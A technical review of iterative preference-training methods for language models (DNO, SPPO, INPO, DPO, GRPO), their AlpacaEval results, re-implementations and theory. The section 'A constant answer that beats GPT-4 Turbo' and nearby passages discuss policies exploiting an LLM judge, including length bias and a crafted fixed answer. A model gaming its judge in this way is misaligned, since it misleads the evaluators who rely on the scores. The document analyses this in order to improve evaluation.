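For each of the benchmark's 805 prompts, a judging model (GPT-4 Turbo by default) compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 per cent by definition.

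Because judges tend to prefer longer answers, Dubois and colleagues added a correction in 2024. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,L + c_x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to prompt $x$, $a$ is the model's overall advantage, $L$ grows with how much longer its answer is than its opponent's, and $c_x$ allows for prompts that suit the model better or worse. The length-controlled win rate is the average $p$ that the regression predicts when $L = 0$. The correction nearly doubles the win rate of GPT-4-0613, an older model that writes shorter answers, from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent.

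Rosset and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled win rates and scores on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.93 for raw win rates. This correlation holds across a broad range of models, but it may be weaker for a policy trained with the judge as its supervisor.

### The claims of 2024

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 before and after training, as the developers of each method reported them.

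| Method | Starting model | Supervisor | Prompts | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 60,000 | 3 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| DNO, larger run | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 600,000 | 6 | 10.8 | 33.1 |
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM, 0.4B | 60,000 | 3 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | 60,000 | 3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | Preference model, 8B | 60,000 | 3 | 16.0 | 42.6 |

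The larger DNO run raised the raw win rate from 7.0 to 34.4 per cent. Rosset and colleagues describe the gain as 7 to 33 per cent, which compares the starting model's raw win rate with the trained model's length-controlled one. They started from a checkpoint that had gone through one pass of supervised fine-tuning, and two more passes of fine-tuning alone would have raised its length-controlled win rate to 15.9 per cent.

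The larger run did not improve steadily. Its length-controlled score fell to 9.0 in the first round, then jumped from 22.9 to 32.1 between the fourth and fifth. The model barely improved overall on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Its average went from 6.88 to 6.97 after six rounds, with a peak of 7.42 after the second.

SPPO used no responses or labels from GPT-4. Wu and colleagues report that the Mistral model's score rose from 17.1 per cent to 24.8, 26.9 and then 28.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, its score rose from 12.6 to 23.3, while its MT-Bench average rose only slightly, from 7.51 to 7.59.

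For INPO, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and ran a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons to pick the best and worst as the training pair. Their model's Arena-Hard score rose from 10.2 to 37.8 and its MT-Bench average from 7.52 to 8.43.

### Why these scores do not form a ranking

INPO has the highest score in the table, but it also used a newer base model than DNO and a preference model about twenty times the size of PairRM. DNO had the strongest supervisor and could train on that supervisor's responses. No two methods in the table share both a starting model and a supervisor.

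The same model can score differently in different papers. Before any further training, Llama 3 8B Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 22.9 per cent in Wu and colleagues' paper, 24.8 in Zhang and colleagues', 28.6 in Nan and colleagues' and 32.0 in Kim and colleagues'. The prompts are identical, so the differences probably come from factors such as the sampling settings, the prompt format or the version of the judge. This 9-point spread is larger than many of the claimed differences between methods, so only comparisons within a single paper are informative.

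### A re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the practical version of DNO from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024 and published the study in 2026. They divided about 64,000 prompts into three sets and used one set in each round. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response and scored it along with five responses from the policy.

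The evaluation used AlpacaEval's prompts with GPT-4o as both the judge and the main opponent, so the scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

| Round | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Llama, characters | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw | Mistral, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 | 35.5 | 2,237 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1,375 |
| 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 3,281 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 2,424 |
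| 2 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 3,626 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3,786 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 7,506 |

Both models improved in every round. After one round of DNO, the Llama model already scored higher than after three passes of offline DPO, which reached 37.0 per cent. After three rounds it scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at 41.4. Tsai and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of a better algorithm. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with SimPO, an offline relative of DPO, had already outscored its 70B counterpart on the public leaderboard.

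The results depend partly on the opponent. Against GPT-4-0613, offline DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 66.4 per cent, higher than DNO's after one round (61.4) or two (64.9). DNO overtook it only in the third round, with 70.2. The Mistral model's score against this opponent stopped rising after the second round, although its answers kept getting longer.

Tsai and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as the supervisor with larger open-weight models. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scoring the responses, the Llama policy kept 62 per cent of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o, and its raw win rate barely changed, from 48.3 to 47.5 per cent. With Mistral Large scoring, the Mistral policy kept 82 per cent of its length-controlled gain. But Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs, so the result shows only that an open-weight model can do the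 scoring.

A full run with GPT-4o took about 126,000 API calls and 35 to 45 hours, with sampling and training on four A100 GPUs.

### Which parts of DNO matter

Further runs removed or changed one part of the procedure at a time. They all used the Llama model with GPT-4o as supervisor.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
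| Teacher's response always counts as preferred | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

The last variant started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that checkpoint. Each change therefore lowered the length-controlled win rate by between 6 and 10 points. Always preferring the teacher's response amounts to SPIN with GPT-4o's responses as the demonstrations. It probably does badly because the policy's own responses were often better. By the third round, the policy's response beat GPT-4o's in 7,602 pairs and lost to it in 6,057.

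In raw win rate, by contrast, none of the changes lowered the score by more than 3.5 points, and one variant scored slightly higher than the full procedure. The full procedure's advantage over that variant therefore comes entirely from the length correction, which unexpectedly raised the score of the run with the longest answers and lowered the scores of those with shorter ones. A small number of very long answers may explain this. In the main Llama run, about 5 per cent of responses reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. If such answers usually lose, the regression estimates a negative effect of length and adjusts the model's score upwards. Tsai and colleagues have not validated the correction for answers this long, so these ablations are weak evidence until someone repeats them with answers of equal length.

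Variation between runs is a second reason for caution. Tsai and colleagues trained every configuration once. The procedure with five samples and a margin of two scored 45.3 per cent in the main run, 43.9 in the ablation run and 37.7 in a third run that used separate training scripts and capped the number of updates.

Increasing the number of samples per prompt from one to seven made little difference to the score, even though it raised the number of training pairs from about 6,700 to 69,000. With one sample, the policy's response is compared only with the teacher's. That run scored 44.9 per cent, slightly more than the run with five samples, so comparing the policy's responses with one another had no measurable benefit in this experiment.

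To test whether the separate rounds matter, Rosset and colleagues' original DNO paper includes an ablation that pools the pairs from all three rounds, shuffles them and trains the starting model on them for one pass. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 22.6 with normal DNO to 18.6, slightly below offline DPO's 19.5. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffled online data lose most of their advantage on many tasks. On MT-Bench, however, the shuffled version scored highest, at 7.70 compared with 7.48 for normal DNO. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more for this comparison because it has ten times as many prompts.

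### Judges that favour their own students

Preference leakage occurs when the training data came from the same model that judges the benchmark, or from a closely related model. The judge may then reward the policy for resembling the judge. Dawei Li and colleagues, in 2026 results cited by Tsai and colleagues, scored how much judges favour their own student models. The score averaged about 24 per cent when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and between 3 and 9 per cent when the two models belonged to the same family. These figures come from other models and tasks, so we can't simply subtract them from DNO's gains.

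Of the three methods, DNO has the most overlap between training and evaluation. In the original experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the training responses, labelled all of them, judged the benchmark and supplied the opponent's answers. In the re-implementation, GPT-4o did all four, and its own response was the preferred one in 23 to 67 per cent of the new pairs, depending on the round. SPPO and INPO did not train on the judge's responses, but the judge may have influenced them indirectly if the data used to train their preference models included GPT-4's judgements.

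The runs with open-weight supervisors partly test for preference leakage. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scoring the responses, the Llama policy gained 8.4 points, compared with 13.6 with GPT-4o. Leakage could explain the 5.2-point difference, but GPT-4o could also be the better supervisor. Leakage could also explain some of the loss from removing teacher responses, since a policy trained without them has less chance to pick up GPT-4o's style. But it can't be the only factor, because the variant that always preferred GPT-4o's response lost even more.

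Human raters or a judge from an unrelated model family would help separate these explanations. Tsai and colleagues used neither, and they list an outside judge among the most important missing checks.

### A constant answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo

Tsai and colleagues report a more basic weakness, which Zheng and colleagues found in 2025. A "model" that answered every question with the same text, crafted to mislead the judge, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 on the same scale, so the benchmark rated a useless answer far above a capable model despite its length correction.

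This does not show that policies trained with DNO, SPPO or INPO cheat. On-policy training can only reinforce responses that the policy already gives occasionally, and an ordinary chat model is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance. But training can much more easily find milder ways to win the judge's preference. The Mistral policy's answers grew to more than five times their original length, as we would expect if it had learned to exploit a preference for long answers, although longer answers can also be more informative.

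The risk is greater when the same model supervises training and judges the benchmark, because training and the benchmark then reward answers that exploit the same weaknesses. With SPPO and INPO, this can happen only where their preference models share a weakness with GPT-4 Turbo. For all three methods, a high score shows that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the answers, but we need other evidence to conclude that they are better.

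### Nash-type losses against iterative DPO

DNO's practical version uses the DPO loss, so its scores provide little evidence about losses designed for the preference game. SPPO and INPO use their own losses, and both papers include runs of iterative DPO from the same starting model with the same supervisor. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three rounds.

| Starting model and supervisor | Start | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
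|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, PairRM | 17.1 | 22.3 | 28.5 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, pairwise preference model | 16.0 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, scalar reward model | 16.0 | 28.3 | Not tested | 37.6 |

SPPO beat iterative DPO in both papers, by 6.2 and 4.3 points. The second result is more convincing because it comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had no stake in SPPO. INPO's lead over iterative DPO is much larger, at 14.1 points with the preference model, but the group that developed INPO reported it.

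The results also depend heavily on tuning. Snorkel, an AI company, had trained the same Mistral model with iterative DPO, using the same prompts and PairRM, and its version scored 26.4 per cent. This is 4.1 points more than Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO run and only 2.1 points less than SPPO.

Tsai and colleagues' baselines show that SPPO and online DPO can make a model worse when they are barely tuned. They ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after trying only two learning rates, and the model's score fell from 31.7 per cent to 31.3 with SPPO and 29.9 with online DPO. Wu and colleagues had gained almost 16 points with SPPO on the previous Llama model. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about either method from these runs, so their study doesn't show whether DNO is better than SPPO.

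The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two methods. Wu and colleagues also trained the Mistral model with an iterative version of IPO. The final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy with PairRM as judge, but it scored 20.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with SPPO's 28.5. They attribute the reversal to PairRM's bias towards long answers, since the IPO policy's answers were about 600 characters longer than SPPO's.

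Among the Nash-type methods themselves, later comparisons, such as the test of EGPO against MPO by Zhou and colleagues, have found only small differences.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics problems don't need a judge, because the final answer is either right or wrong. All three papers report accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The test set has about 1,300 problems, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of 1 to 1.4 percentage points.

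| Starting model | Method | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, 7B | DNO | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Iterative DPO | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SPPO | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SPPO | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | Iterative DPO | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | SPPO | 73.4 | 80.9 |
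| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | INPO | 73.4 | 80.8 |

DNO's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9.3 points while its win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled. Rosset and colleagues emphasise that the average over six benchmarks rose from 65.2 to 67.5, but GSM8K is the only one of the six on which the model has to write out a solution, and the others are multiple-choice. Format could explain part of the fall, since the policy had learned to write long chat answers and GSM8K calls for short worked solutions.

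The Mistral model kept its accuracy when trained with SPPO, but lost almost 10 points with iterative DPO and about 5 with Snorkel's version of iterative DPO. This is some evidence that SPPO's bounded targets damage other abilities less than the DPO loss does, at least for this model and supervisor.

Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods improved accuracy by between 7 and 8 points, and they suggest that preference training helps the model use abilities it already has. Their starting model had been through supervised fine-tuning only, so it probably had more room to improve than the finished chat models that Wu and colleagues used. This can't be the whole explanation, because DNO also started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy fell. INPO's 14-point lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval disappears here, so better arithmetic doesn't explain why the judge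 preferred its answers.

These runs all date from 2024. More recent work on checkable tasks, such as that of Lanchantin and colleagues, compares iterative DPO with reinforcement learning rather than with Nash-type losses.

### Do cyclic preferences matter in practice?

The main theoretical argument for the Nash-type methods is that they can handle cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, because they trained INPO with two supervisors. INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points with a scalar reward model, which can't produce cycles, and by 14.1 points with a pairwise preference model, which can. About two-thirds of INPO's advantage therefore appeared without cyclic preferences. This part may come from the squared loss, which avoids DPO's over-confident updates, or from better tuning.

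Zhang and colleagues take the higher scores with the preference model as support for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But they also note that the preference model is more accurate than the reward model on RewardBench, which tests how well such models pick the better response. That greater accuracy would help even if preferences never formed a cycle. Switching to the preference model also raised iterative DPO's score by 5.4 points on Arena-Hard, but barely raised it on AlpacaEval.

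Ahmed and colleagues' measurements also suggest that cycles are rare under PairRM, the supervisor in the SPPO experiments.

The training runs also differ greatly from the algorithms that would find a minimax winner. Wu and colleagues set SPPO's step size $\eta$ to 1,000. At that value, a response with a win rate of 0.7 has a target of 200 units of log-probability, which is often more than any policy could reach, and the self-play bound gives no guarantee. Zhang and colleagues trained on the best and worst of eight samples, while the proof for INPO's loss requires two independent ones. The self-play theorem covers the average of the policies from all rounds, but none of the three papers reports results for that average. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test cyclic preferences.

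AlpacaEval could not detect the benefit anyway, because it measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, whereas a minimax winner is defined by its worst result against any opponent. The two measures can differ widely. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation test, for example, the policy that specialised in beating the reference usually lost to the self-play policy. To show that Nash-type methods have the theoretical benefit in practice, researchers would have to train new opponents to beat each finished policy and compare how often they succeed.

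## Supervised fitting compared with reinforcement learning

In each round, iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO fit the policy directly to the preference labels. RLHF instead uses the labels to train a reward or preference model, then optimises the policy against that model with reinforcement learning. This takes more compute and adds no new preference data, yet it often gives better results. Much of the benefit seems to come from the reward or preference model, which a supervised loop can also use.

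### Two routes to the same likelihood

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods can produce exactly the same policy. In the simplest case, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, so the KL penalty just rewards variety. Suppose also that the reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies, $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$.

Training the reward model then means maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. Fitting the policy directly means maximising the same sum with $\log \pi$ in place of $r$. Since the candidates are the same, the best reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy. Reinforcement learning on this reward maximises

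$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

which is highest at $\pi = \hat\pi$. If eight of ten labels favour the first of two responses, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 4$, and both routes lead to a policy that gives the first response 80 per cent of the time. If the supervisor's true preference is 70 per cent, both make the same error.

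The result holds for any number of labels and any coverage, but it requires exact optimisation. If the reference policy isn't uniform, the policy class must also contain the best unrestricted policy. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, supports the same conclusion. The reward model is computed from the labels, so neither the model nor the responses it scores can contain more information about the supervisor than the labels did. This limit applies only to a fixed set of labels. If the supervisor judges new responses every round, the new labels add information however the developer uses them.

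DAgger embodies the usual argument for interaction, which is that learners see their own mistakes and learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, which can't delete a token once they have written it. A model can still correct itself later in the response, so the objection is strongest for short answers such as the summaries in their experiments.

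### A controlled comparison

To find out why practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Offline DPO used about 92,900 human preference pairs. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with the reward model, paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one, and trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings.

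GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 prompts. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, with a sampling error of about 2 points for each score. Training on smaller fractions of the preference data left the gap roughly unchanged. A further online round starting from the offline DPO policy also improved it without new human labels, while a second pass of offline DPO did less well. The advantage also appeared in the regularised likelihood, so it was not just a result of using GPT-4o as the judge.

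This experiment used no policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO. The online version is one round of iterative DPO with a reward model as the supervisor, so the gap shows the value of learning a reward model and applying it to fresh samples.

### Rival explanations

One explanation, which Tang and colleagues favoured after their own experiments, is that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these samples come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they add no new information. In principle, a developer could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. But even without new information, fresh samples could make an imperfect training process work better. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, the same pairs worked less well in a different order, which suggests that fresh samples do help in this way.

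Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example. Two results count against this: adding a KL penalty on fresh samples closed only part of the gap, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues add that both versions in their experiment used the same regularised loss, but this argument is weaker because fresh pairs cover the policy's output better, so the same loss restrains the policy more.

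Redundant samples might also make the optimisation easier, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the solution is already determined. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset to the online round. This nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the win rate.

Another possible explanation is that reward models gain more than policies from varied data, since the human preference pairs came from many different models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced those pairs with samples from the fine-tuned policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o. An online round on top of offline DPO still helped, which counts against the explanation. But an online round from the fine-tuned policy now only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of response. We would also expect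 this result if much of the original gap came from which models produced the responses in the pairs, whereas a reward model that was valuable in itself should have helped here too.

The remaining candidate explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with two that use a policy's log-probabilities as the reward, one with DPO's reference policy and one without. The ordinary model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the DPO version was the least accurate. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many sampled summaries. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) likewise reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently does worse than an explicit model, in tests on chat, summarisation and instruction following with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.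 In the DICE experiments, however, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than an explicit model trained on the same data did. Even if reward models do generalise better, that would itself need explaining, because both kinds of model start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same labels.

### Simple judges and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is often simpler than generating, a difference they call the generation-verification gap, and that simpler functions take fewer examples to learn. The first stage, training a reward model, finds a fairly simple judge that fits the labels. The second stage, reinforcement learning, then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple judges, while direct fitting searches all policies.

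In his thesis, Swamy illustrates this with a maze. The reward only has to identify the goal, but the policy has to specify a direction from every square. In a maze with 400 squares there are 400 possible goals, but $4^{400}$ ways to assign one of four directions to each square. In standard learning bounds, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 6 for the goals and 555 for the policies. Given the goal and the layout, the learner can compute the directions without further labels. Reinforcement learning therefore uses more compute but needs less preference data.

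DPO can't escape this cost by treating the policy as a reward model. A policy's score for the next token has to summarise every way the response could continue, in the form

$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} \exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token. An ordinary reward model only has to score finished responses. The function $Q$ contains no information about preferences beyond what is in $r$, but it can take a much deeper network to represent.

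Offline fitting would give the same result as the two-stage method if developers could restrict it to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove this assuming the policy class contains all those optimal policies, but they know of no practical way to impose the restriction other than training the judge first. Their explanation also depends on neural networks favouring simple functions even when they could represent complicated ones. Swamy notes that it doesn't apply to lookup tables, where the reward and the policy have the same number of entries.

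### Tests of the explanation

For summarisation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. But enlarging the policy improved the results. Both findings fit the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

The explanation also implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging and generating are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had little to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and labels, and the online round gained at most about 1 point over offline DPO.

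In the other task, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To score summaries perfectly, a reward model would need to have memorised every reference summary, and a model that had memorised them could output them directly. The online round did not raise the score, even though another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

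Both results match the prediction, but they have simpler explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for variety among 25 samples. A reward model that isn't given the reference summary may predict ROUGE-L poorly, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help whether or not judging summaries is easier than writing them. A more demanding test would use a task where the reward model is accurate and the responses vary, but where judging a response is no easier than writing one.

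The gap should also vanish with unlimited preference data, since enough labels would determine the policy everywhere. The experiments showed no sign of this, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the available data are far too limited for that. They expect the gap to widen on tasks that need longer planning, such as those for language-model agents, but they did not test such tasks.

### Judging without being able to generate

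In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute one part of this account. They prove that a policy can learn to rank responses through its log-ratios without learning to produce the good ones. Its implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the starting model is right once in a trillion samples, the trained one may still be right only about once in 45 million.

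They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model generated no correct routes, yet it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward model.

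Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to exact wording. Raising a response's log-probability may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole text, which is likely to be similar for a response and its paraphrase. In tests on six models, implicit rewards did worse than explicit rewards on paraphrased and translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from training.

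This weakens the claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the model also has to learn to generate. It doesn't refute the broader case for a separate judge, and it partly supports that case, because a policy can fit its preference labels almost perfectly and still be useless as a generator. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't show that a policy's responses are good. Fresh samples wouldn't help with the Hamiltonian cycles, because the model never produced a correct one for a judge to reward.

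### When a model is too small for its job

The likelihood argument assumes that the reward and policy classes match. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when the classes don't match. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

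| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent the optimum | Both routes reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy model cannot | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win; if the classes match, they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

When only the policy model is too small, reinforcement learning uses the policy's limited capacity to raise the reward, while DPO uses it to predict preference labels. Shi and colleagues give an example in which fresh samples do not close the gap between the two methods, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO's gradient close to that of the reward objective. When only the reward model is too small, it loses information that fitting the policy directly to the preferences would have kept.

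They also show that a reward model can need far fewer labels than DPO when both models are large enough. In their example, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but DPO training does not preserve this simple structure. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward learner that searches for a small set of features has an error of about $k \log d / n$. For 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these errors are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. A more practical estimator, which penalises large weights, reaches about 0.03. The example makes the generation-verification argument precise, but its reward learner is designed to exploit simplicity, and it is an assumption that neural reward models tend to do the same.

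### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the main rival to the supervised losses in current work on reasoning. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sets out the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to a prompt from a recent copy of the policy.
2. Give each response a reward $R_i$, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
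3. Compute each response's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, within the group.
4. Raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of the others, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy.

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others $-0.58$. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the group provides no signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out prompts that produce such groups.

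GRPO also works with pairwise preferences if the reward is a response's win rate within its group. Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is always 0.5, and the numerator of the advantage is the same centred win rate that SPPO uses as its target. GRPO is then close to the practical version of SPO, except that it divides by the standard deviation of the group's win rates. With two responses, win rates of 0.52 and 0.48 therefore give advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, just as 1 and 0 would, so a near-tie has as much influence as a clear preference.

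With groups of two, GRPO's first step also points in the same direction as DPO's if both give whole responses equal weight. The methods then diverge because DPO keeps fitting stored pairs while GRPO draws new samples. Refreshing DPO's pairs reduces this difference, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO with refreshed pairs performed similarly to GRPO.

### The cost of one round

The table gives a rough estimate of the compute required, based on Swamy and colleagues' settings and assuming one prompt for each of their 92,900 preference pairs. The GRPO column is hypothetical and uses the same samples and reward model.

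| | Offline DPO | One DPO round with a reward model | GRPO on the same samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 92,900 | The same 92,900 | The same 92,900 |
| Updates to train the reward model | None | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Responses sampled and scored | None | 2.32 million | 2.32 million |
| Responses used for policy gradients | 185,800 | 185,800 | 2.32 million |
| Policy updates, 256 responses each | 726 | 726 | About 9,070 |

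The samples total up to 123 million tokens, at up to 53 tokens each. DPO then trains on only two of the 25 responses to each prompt, while GRPO, as *F-TIS* (2026) describes it, computes gradients for all of them. GRPO's gradient step therefore processes 12.5 times as many responses, although it also learns from those in the middle of the ranking. With eight responses per prompt, the ratio would fall to four. Replacing the reward model with a pairwise judge would require far more computation, because comparing every pair of the 25 responses takes 300 comparisons per prompt, or about 28 million in all.

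DPO needs less memory than PPO, but GRPO also saves memory by dropping the extra network PPO uses to estimate expected reward. *F-TIS* cites work suggesting that the KL term uses memory and compute without helping GRPO training, and GRPO without that term does not need a reference policy. If a program checks the answers, it does not need a reward model either. In a batched DPO round, the developer can score all the responses and compute the reference policy's log-probabilities before training, so the extra models do not have to be in memory while the policy trains.

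Stored pairs also make a supervised round easier to repeat or restart, and Shi and colleagues describe DPO as more stable than two-stage RLHF for this reason. But a supervised loss can still cause problems, such as DPO's over-confident updates, while reinforcement learning has difficulty with stale samples.

### What released models use

Developers of reasoning models have favoured reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning. *F-TIS* describes GRPO and its derivatives as recent tools for improving reasoning and instruction following. Mathematics and code suit this approach because a program can check many of the answers.

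Developers also still train on preference pairs, offline for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 and in rounds for Snorkel's version of Mistral. These examples don't show how common each approach is. A released model also reflects its developer's data, compute and engineering experience, so the choice of training method is weak evidence that the alternative would have done worse.
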